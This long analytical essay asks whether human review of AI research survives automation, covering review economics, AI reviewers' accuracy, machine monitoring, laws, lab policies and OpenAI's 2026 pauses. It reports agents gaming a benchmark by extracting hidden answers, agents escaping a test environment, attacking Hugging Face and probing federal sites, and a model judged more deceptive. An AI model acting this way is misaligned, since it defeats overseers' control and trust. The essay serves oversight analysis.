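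Whitfill and Wu ask what happens after someone invents an AI that perfectly replaces human researchers. Human review can't be a bottleneck in their model, because the AI would do the reviewing too. Catalini and colleagues assume nearly the reverse, that machine work becomes abundant and checking stays scarce. Tadepalli includes human tasks but leaves out computing power for experiments. So none of the three shows whether reviewers or chips would run short first. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about labour and computing, which is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A lab could ask the same question about reviewers.

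### When a check pays for itself

Even a review that slows research can be worth having. A check pays for itself when

chance of a mistake × catch rate × loss avoided > cost of reviewer's time + cost of delay.

The loss avoided is the extra loss a mistake would cause if it were found later, or never, instead of now. If an automatic test would catch the same mistake an hour later, human review avoids very little loss. The figures below are invented and assume that reviewers' time costs $200 an hour.

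| | Routine code change | Medium experiment | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious mistake | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Loss avoided | $2,000 | $20,000 | $50 million |
| **Expected benefit** | **$16** | **$2,000** | **$750,000** |
| Reviewers' time | $100 | $400 | $40,000 |
| Delay | $20 | $100 | $250,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$120** | **$500** | **$290,000** |

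Reviewing the code change costs more than seven times what it saves, and would be worthwhile only if the average loss were above $15,000. The training run is worth reviewing even though the reviewers miss most of the problems, because the loss is so large. The savings in computing power alone justify reviewing the experiment. If the experiment cost a tenth as much, the lab might as well run it without review.

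For the training run, reviewers' wages are a small part of the cost. If the run occupies the cluster for 100 days, each day is worth $500,000. The table assumes that a five-day review delays the run but that the lab still gets 90% of the cluster's value from other work. If the cluster stood idle instead, the delay would cost $2.5 million, and the review would no longer be worth its cost. Labs can avoid the delay by reviewing the next run while the previous one is still going. When computing power is scarce, the cluster is also less likely to stand idle, since other work is usually waiting for the chips.

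The loss from a routine change depends heavily on how soon someone notices the mistake. Suppose a mistake costs $100 a day until it is noticed and $1,500 to fix. If a colleague notices after five days, the total is $2,000, as in the table. If nobody notices for 200 days, the total is $21,500, and review becomes worth its cost. Even a change that is easy to reverse can cause a large loss if the mistake goes unnoticed. The code that silently drops every unrated mathematics problem takes seconds to undo, but it could affect months of research first.

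This rule predicts that review will go first from cheap steps where mistakes are quickly noticed and easy to undo, and last from expensive decisions that nobody can take back. Catalini and colleagues reach a less comforting prediction. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

w × t ÷ S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and S is the expert's experience. They include t because whoever approves the work has to answer for it until then. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years. Long-delayed tasks are therefore the ones that companies can least afford to check, and in this model companies go ahead with them anyway if agents do them cheaply.

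Part of the disagreement comes from a simplification in their basic model, which assumes that a company will spend the same amount on checking any task, whether it is a one-line fix or a $50 million run. If that budget rises with the possible loss, people will keep reviewing expensive decisions for longer. But slow feedback could still limit the catch rate, because a committee will struggle to see a flaw that would take a year of use to reveal. So human review may last longest for large training runs and still do little about the flaws that take longest to appear.

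Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive over time, because people gain experience by doing the work. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on hands-on work and deliberate practice. If that time falls from 60% of the week to 10%, experience eventually falls to a sixth, and each check costs six times as much at the same wage. Experts may also charge more as they become scarcer. Experts' corrections also give companies data for training the next agents, which makes automation even cheaper. Practice sessions could preserve the skill, but a lab would have to pay for hours that produce no research.

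### Which checks have gone first?

The record so far broadly fits the prediction. Individual agent actions were among the first to lose routine human approval, when Claude Code made automatic approval its default. People at OpenAI, however, still decide whether to scale up or release a model. Users also reject a much larger share of an agent's plans than of its individual commands.

But the expensive decisions also happen to be rare. A lab with too few reviewers would drop the permission prompts first because there are so many of them, even if it never thought about losses. Decisions that are both frequent and expensive, such as medium-sized experiments, would distinguish the two explanations. Under the value-of-a-check rule, labs should keep reviewing these experiments, but the capacity model predicts that their reviewers will soon have too much to read. Labs publish almost nothing about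 how they review these experiments.

Public code repositories fit the rule less well. People still review nearly 80% of ordinary changes there, and many of those must be small and easy to undo. Habit and project settings that require approval before a merge probably explain some of this. Review also teaches people about the code, a benefit the rule leaves out. Review coverage fell most at a few dozen high-volume accounts, which suggests that volume mattered, though their changes may also have been less risky.

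The rule does worst at predicting how carefully people review. For instance, developers on safety-critical systems generally reported approving without a close look more often than other developers did, although the larger possible losses should have made them more careful. One likely reason is that reviewers save time by approving quickly, while most of the loss from a mistake falls on the employer or the users. An organisation can require a check because the stakes are high, but the reviewer still decides how much attention to give it.

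### Competition and losses to outsiders

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. In the training-run example, the review cost $290,000 and had an expected benefit of $750,000. Suppose a rival is close behind, and releasing the model five days later would lose the company another $500,000 in sales. The review would then cost $790,000, so skipping it would be more profitable even though the run is just as risky.

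If every company took the same five days, none would lose ground to the others, and the review would be worth doing again. Anthropic makes this argument about slowing AI development in general. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. A shared review period would be a much smaller request than a pause, but companies would still need some way to check that their rivals had done the review and not merely waited five days.

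Competition matters more when a mistake also hurts people outside the company. Suppose a flawed model would cause $150 million of harm to others on top of the company's own $50 million loss. The review's expected benefit to everyone is 5% × 30% × $200 million = $3 million, almost four times its cost. The company skips the review because it counts only its own expected benefit of $750,000, which is less than the cost.

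This gap is central to Catalini and colleagues' explanation of why companies use unchecked AI. They measure the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of agent work, the share of it that nobody reliably checks, and how far the agents depart from what people want. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, 40% of it goes unchecked, and a tenth of that is misdirected, the result is 40 hours of work that only looks productive. The harm grows as agents do more work, even if the agents get no worse.

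One remedy is to make companies pay for more of the damage, through legal liability or insurance premiums that depend on how well they check. In the example, bearing a twentieth of the outside harm would raise the review's value to the company from $750,000 to $862,500, enough to cover the review's cost despite the rival. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the training run. Catalini and colleagues therefore also want standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit. It would be very hard to make anyone pay for harm from a flaw that surfaces years later, in a successor trained partly on the original model's output.

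## Can AI judge research well enough to replace human reviewers?

Human review of experiments and research directions takes scarce expert time, so a lab has little reason to keep it unless people notice things that AI reviewers miss. AI already seems at least as good as specialists at some parts of research judgement, such as guessing which of two methods will score better. It is less reliable at noticing when a plausible experiment can't support its conclusion. People also still choose most of the research questions and decide what counts as success.

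### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research judgement using records of its researchers working with Claude Code between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where a researcher took a detour that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

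The judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best in November 2025, and 64% of the time when it was Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best in April 2026.

Anthropic concedes that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice could be improved. Almost any sensible alternative has a fair chance of beating a choice that is known to have gone badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers took detours at a share d of their decisions and made strong moves at the rest, the model would win

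0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

of the comparisons. That reaches one half only when d is about 68%, so the model would match the researchers overall only if they were going wrong about two thirds of the time. This is a rough figure, since the 20% covers several models and many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves.

The AI judge is another weakness. It had the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it stayed hidden. Hindsight would have helped the models at the detours and the researchers at the strong moves, so it may have exaggerated both results. A Claude judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own, though the 20% shows it doesn't always pick Claude's suggestion.

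The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same moments. But the newer model still isn't a dependable second opinion. Researchers don't know in advance which steps are detours, so one who followed the model's advice at every step would often abandon a good plan.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Deciding which experiments should get computing power partly requires predicting their results, and people aren't very good at it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and tested whether AI and human specialists could predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for searching older papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585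 new pairs. On 45 pairs about language models, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five specialists, which is about chance.

The system got only seven more of those 45 pairs right than the specialists, who spent an average of nine minutes on each. The result is therefore weak evidence that the system was better, but it suggests that experienced researchers find the task very hard. The system also got 63.6% right on unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have seen.

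Models without special training did much worse at first. Even in May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 61.1% on a similar task, while a small model trained on past results scored 77.1%.

General models can now make useful predictions about experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five current models could predict the effects of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea that Opus rated highest from a large set would achieve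 about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

All five models underestimated large changes, and some predictions were badly wrong. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change intended to worsen a program that identifies dog breeds. Opus 5.5 also expected a large drop in the program's score, but it rose substantially.

Imperfect predictions can still save a lot of computing. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. With this guidance, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the performance that had taken it 24 hours without it. A lab that gets results like these has little reason to have people rank small experiments.

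But in all these studies, people had already set the goal, so none of the models had to judge whether a benchmark was worth improving. Bansal's runs also lasted at most 15 minutes, whereas a lab's big, risky projects can take months and are too few to provide much training data.

### Reviewing papers and experiment designs

The AI Scientist is a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of the system's reviewer with the decisions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human benchmark came from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, that measured how well human reviewers agreed with one another.

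| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reviewer's success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The human reviewers and the AI reviewer had equal scores, but the humans rejected many papers that the conference accepted, while the AI accepted many that the conference rejected.

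This difference matters a lot for a lab that wants to stop bad work. Suppose agents write 100 reports, of which 32 are good. At the AI reviewer's rates, 27 good reports and 35 bad ones would pass. At the human rates, 15 good and 12 bad would pass. A stricter AI reviewer might do better, and so might a model released since Lu and colleagues submitted their paper in July 2025. But conference decisions are an unreliable standard, and matching them doesn't show that a reviewer can tell whether a result is true.

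One of three papers written by the AI Scientist scored well enough to be accepted at an ICLR workshop that took 70% of submissions. But people had picked the most promising work at each stage, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Planted errors are a better test of whether AI reviewers find mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark of 357 errors inserted into 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. The share of errors found varied by about 50 percentage points across three leading models given the same instructions, so which model a lab uses for review could matter more than whether it uses one.

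Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested how well AI models review experiments before anyone runs them. They took designs from well-regarded machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one serious flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. About a fifth of the flaws were confounded comparisons, in which something else changes along with the thing under test. For example, a comparison of easy and hard maths problems is confounded if the easy ones are also better written. The models saw both versions of each design and had to pick the sounder one.

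Claude Opus 5 picked the original design over the flawed version in 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs, counting only pairs where it picked the original in both presentation orders. Random guessing would score 25%. Real reviewers, though, rarely have a flawless version of the same design for comparison. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

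These scores may somewhat understate how well AI reviewers perform, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, and their human checks suggest that about 14% of the pairs contain no clear flaw. But real research can have several flaws, which makes review harder. The benchmark shows that AI reviewers are unreliable, but it has no score for unaided people, so we can't tell from it whether human reviewers would do better.

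In their explanations, the models often identified the relevant problem but excused it because the design was detailed or followed common practice. One model accepted a design that leaked information about the answers, partly because the proposal disclosed the leak. The models scored higher when told that one design was flawed, and higher still when told the type of flaw. A researcher who asks "what else differs between these two groups?" may therefore get a much better review than one who asks whether the experiment looks sound. Asking such specific questions takes judgement, but much less time than reading everything.

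### What people supplied in the April 2026 project

In Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97% of the gap. The agents' result may not mean that AI can do without human judgement.

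Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that people chose this problem because it had a single objective measure of success, which most problems in AI safety lack. People also wrote the scoring rules, chose the models and prepared the data. They gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents settled on similar ideas, and the share of the gap they recovered fell from more than four times the human researchers' share to less than three times.

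The methods transferred unevenly to new tasks. The best recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant gain.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the method in that trial had recovered 78% of the gap, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that recovered 97% would have done. The researchers suspect that their own simple set-up caused the failure.

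The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. In the coding task, an agent that was supposed to judge whether programs were right ran them instead. Agents also extracted hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was extreme, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

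This is the main objection to letting a fixed measure replace a reviewer. The problem can also arise without cheating. *Beyond Execution* (2026) points out that a program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers even though the experiment no longer tests the original claim. The risk is especially high when an agent has to work around limited computing power or missing software.

Testing methods on fresh data is a good defence against shortcuts, but the data must be really different. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the project's harder test questions. Anthropic caught the cheating and disqualified those entries, and concluded that automated research needs people to inspect the methods as well as the results. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. They expect checking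 to become harder if agents optimise only for results and their ideas become less familiar.

### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer built from the same model as the author may share its misconceptions. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving six. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misconception the reviewer shares, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those but still 70% of the rest. Twelve mistakes remain. A second copy of the same reviewer would still leave at least nine. If nothing were shared, a second independent reviewer would leave about two.

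It is harder to show how often this happens. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a small Claude model write scientific code, then compared how well that model and an OpenAI model audited it. The OpenAI model flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs over eight readings, while the Claude model flagged about 26%. But the OpenAI model also flagged 36% of the correct programs, twice the Claude model's rate, and may simply have been more capable or stricter.

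A reviewer model's strictness clearly affects the results. In Dong's tests on general-purpose code, a stronger Claude model blocked far fewer faulty programs than the OpenAI model, but flagged more of them when Dong also counted minor objections. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were too optimistic about their own ideas. Shared errors are a serious possibility, but these studies don't isolate them.

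Labs can reduce the risk by using an AI reviewer from another company. This should work best for mistakes that only one model makes, such as misremembering how a piece of software behaves. It will help less if models from every company have learned the same bad habit from the same papers, such as treating common practice as proof that a method is sound.

Replication is better at exposing lucky results and coding slips. A second agent can rewrite the experiment from its description, without seeing the original code, and run it several times. This looks practical for small experiments, because when Bansal and colleagues had two models implement 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result both times. A large disagreement would therefore be worth investigating. But if the easy maths problems are also better written, every faithful replication will support the same wrong conclusion about ordering.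 Repeating a large training run would also cost too much.

Proofs that a computer can check are the most dependable option where they apply, because the checker verifies every step regardless of who wrote it. This check would have caught the sign error behind the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. And it takes experiments, not proofs, to establish that training on easy problems first will help a real model.

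Simpler software can check part of an experimental report. Dong tested a program that traces every reported number to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log were all wrong in the same way. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also combined software checks with an AI auditor. The software blocked 71.4% of the defective research projects and the auditor caught the rest, though the trial covered only sixteen projects in total.

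Such combinations could take over much of the routine checking of results. They are less likely to replace the person who asks whether the experiment addresses the right question, since a report can match its records perfectly even when the experiment addresses the wrong one.

### Monitoring agents by machine

AI systems also check what agents do while they work. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions on its own systems. They cover about 30,000 agents and include the share of actions its monitoring blocked. People can't watch that many agents, so most of this checking has to be automatic, as it is with Claude Code's permission classifier.

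A low block rate shows that monitoring seldom interrupts the work, and it limits how many false alarms there can be. It doesn't show that the agents behave well or that the monitor catches those that don't. In each of these invented cases, agents take a million actions and the monitor blocks 1,000 of them, or 0.1%.

| Situation | Harmful actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
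|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good monitor, few harmful actions | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Poor monitor, many harmful actions | 10,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,100 |
| No harmful actions | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If people examined the 1,000 blocked actions, they could recognise the last case, because every block would be a false alarm. They couldn't tell the other two cases apart, because those differ in the actions the monitor allowed. To distinguish them, a lab would have to plant harmful actions in a safe environment or have people read a random sample of the allowed actions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and those evaluators could run such tests.

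Even a low block rate can leave people with many actions to review. If 30,000 agents each took 100 actions a day, a block rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 blocked actions daily. Spending one minute on each would take 50 hours, or a full working day for about six people.

Anthropic has had reason to doubt its monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents disclosed in July. Gizmodo quoted Anthropic as writing that its use of agents had reached "a scale that traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for". A block rate measured before such a change in scale is a poor guide to the risk afterwards.

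Even perfect monitoring would leave the research itself to be reviewed, since a misleading experiment may involve no harmful action.

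## Which decisions must people still sign off?

A law or a lab's own rules may require a person to approve a decision even when an AI could judge it equally well. So far, such requirements cover very little AI research. The main laws make developers explain how they manage risk, but mostly let them choose who approves what. The existing requirements come largely from company policies, which the companies can rewrite.

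### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and must cover the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

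Internal use matters because labs give new models to their own researchers before releasing them to the public. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, rules that apply only at release don't address the risks of automated research. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone in particular to approve an experiment, a code change or a training run.

The law affects approvals indirectly. Developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so if a developer promises in its framework that a committee will approve each large training run, skipping the committee breaks the law. The developer can end this duty by removing the committee from its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

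New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state law. Summaries of the two laws mention no requirement for a person to approve a research step. An auditor might discover that a promised approval never happened, but probably long after the decision. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

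Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Companies must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, and can override it or switch it off. These rules could apply when an AI lab uses AI to choose which researchers to hire, but they don't cover its use of AI to do research. An agent that writes training code isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act also exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it reaches the market.

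Lawmakers can require human sign-off, and Article 14 does so in one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain remote face-recognition systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

The most capable general-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code agree to develop, use or release a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Of these texts, the code probably comes closest to requiring sign-off on research, because this commitment can stop development as well as release. But the company makes the decision itself, and for the model as a whole. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, the board of its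 Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

Some industries have stricter rules about the people involved. Bodkin and colleagues cite laws that require knowledge or people to be certified in nuclear plants, medicine manufacturing and financial reporting, though they add that experts understand those systems better than anyone understands an advanced AI model. The 2026 revision of American guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, which might have been a useful template, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

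The broadest demand for human approval is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. It comes from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, and has no legal force.

It is hard to tell what this would require of a lab. Suppose an agent makes 500 changes to the code that will train its successor. On a strict reading, people would have to approve each change, because together the changes improve the system. That would be extremely slow at current volumes. On a loose reading, one committee could approve the final training run without anyone looking at the changes, which would permit nearly everything that labs do now. Bodkin and colleagues hold instead that a lab meets the statement's aim only if its staff understand the work they approve,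 and they propose audits to test this.

### Approvals in company policies

OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", a phrase that doesn't specify who approves it. The company's Safety Advisory Group helps justify the decision. Under OpenAI's separate 2025 Preparedness Framework, this group reviews safety reports and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to AiNews.

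The newer framework also describes a capability level at which a model can insert subtle flaws into software that "survive expert review". At that level, an expert's approval of the model's code would be weak evidence that the code was safe. OpenAI would then have to rely more on limiting what the model can do, or on checks that don't depend on someone spotting the flaw.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out more specific approvals for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It calls for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any such run on its most advanced models. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

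The Chinese journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team makes its case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is also accountable for the safety case, which counts towards performance reviews.

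Requiring three leaders to approve a proposal may add little safety if they all miss the same flaws. Suppose each leader would notice a serious flaw in 30% of flawed proposals. If their judgements were independent, at least one would object to about 66% of those proposals (1 − 0.7³). If all three relied on the same document and overlooked the same things, the figure would stay close to 30%. The dissenting report should help, provided its author has time to examine the underlying work and doesn't depend on the team for a promotion.

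The procedure also makes stopping the default in some cases. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule from August. When automatic monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Uncertainty then delays the lab's work, whereas a tired user faced with an ordinary permission prompt tends to click "approve".

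OpenAI described these guidelines as early, and in late September it was still putting them into practice. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluation could block internal use, but it counts as human sign-off only if a person has to judge the result.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given similar decisions to senior staff and committees. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has internal councils review the company's plan when a model reaches a warning level. Both policies concern dangerous capabilities, so neither would require a person to check whether an ordinary experiment supports its conclusion.

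### How companies can change their promises

Company policies are easier to change than laws. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three developers' policies it compared set conditions for halting development but also allowed for later revision. Anthropic made a large revision in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short.

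At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the governance framework. It presents important changes to the parent foundation's safety committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but the framework doesn't require either body to approve them. Publishing the changes still makes it harder to remove a check without anyone noticing.

Competition could give companies a reason to relax the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that this clause had drawn criticism. Some flexibility is sensible, because a safeguard may do little good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But human review offers little protection in a race if a company can drop it as soon as a competitor does.

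Outside evaluators could make such changes more visible. Anthropic plans to give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI announced in September that it would let outside organisations assess safety while models are still in training. OpenAI's guidelines also say auditors should have enough access to verify a safety case. The promised access goes well beyond testing a finished model, since an embedded evaluator could see whether anyone had challenged a training proposal. However, access alone doesn't let an evaluator stop a run.

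With such access, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have already found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. Outsiders can evidently catch problems that a lab's own staff have missed. They would need different access, and probably different skills, to find out how carefully researchers review experiments.

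### The argument over keeping people in charge

In OpenAI's September account, people set priorities and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy. The account describes current practice and doesn't promise that people will keep those roles. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, went further on the same day. He wanted the labs' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. He also described the challenge of automating research as keeping people "a part of the continued improvement process".

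In November, the debate extended beyond research to society as a whole. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it a "terrible idea" to give AI control. Altman added that people could also lose control by accident. A week later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions to superintelligent AI and thought it should do so in many cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

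On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026) dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, because the requirement could stop a lab that can't demonstrate adequate safeguards. But its effect depends on who judges the safeguards, and a lab that judges its own would be in much the same position as today.

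The leaders agree more than the argument suggests, at least in public, and few of their disagreements concern everyday research. A company could keep people in charge of every decision about superintelligence without anyone reading its agents' code, and even if people read all the code, the company could still build a system that society can't control.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's decisions between July and October 2026 are better evidence than its statements, because people paused work the company wanted to do. The first pause came after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

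| Date in 2026 | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, then pause some training for two weeks | Agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure |
| 7 August | Restrict the Astra model to more secure systems | Early evidence that it might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
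| Late September | Pause training of the latest models again | Further unauthorised behaviour by agents |
| 28 September | Confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra won't be released | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 1 October | Resume training | Tighter security and no internet access |

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Other research continued, some of it under new controls. OpenAI says most of the computing power that Astra-class experiments used from 20 July to 6 August went to runs intended to test security and safety improvements. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended.

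Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted it didn't need one. Both companies were preparing to go public. So competition doesn't always prevent a lab from stopping, even when its main rival carries on. The delay was fairly short, though, and OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

The August restrictions had little effect on the total amount of training. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that this increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the runs that OpenAI analysed. For every 1,000 chips in use before the restrictions, the number used for Astra would have fallen from about 255 to 104 and the number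 used for other models would have risen from 745 to 873, reducing the total by only about 2%.

This covers one week and one type of training, but it suggests that vetoing individual runs can keep a dangerous model off the cluster without slowing research much overall, because researchers find other uses for the chips. A lab that wants to give people time to catch up on their reviews may have to restrict the total amount of work, since otherwise other experiments will replace the vetoed ones and also need review.

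The second pause was even shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later said an internal model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. In October, the company announced that it had resumed training without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The new controls evidently mattered, but the first set hadn't blocked every way to reach the internet.

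GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of people refusing finished work. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its task. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the refusal probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years.

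*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A regulator with the power to refuse approval wouldn't lose sales by doing so, but it would need evidence from inside the lab, and a faulty test could mislead it too.

Human review of OpenAI's largest decisions persisted in 2026, in the sense that people still changed outcomes. It is less certain how well that review works. The public record lists the leaders' refusals but not how many risky proposals they approved, so there is no way to calculate what share of risky proposals they stopped. In July, the leaders acted only after agents had already done damage. Before then, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run that used tools, so some work could go ahead without that check even though people were nominally in charge.

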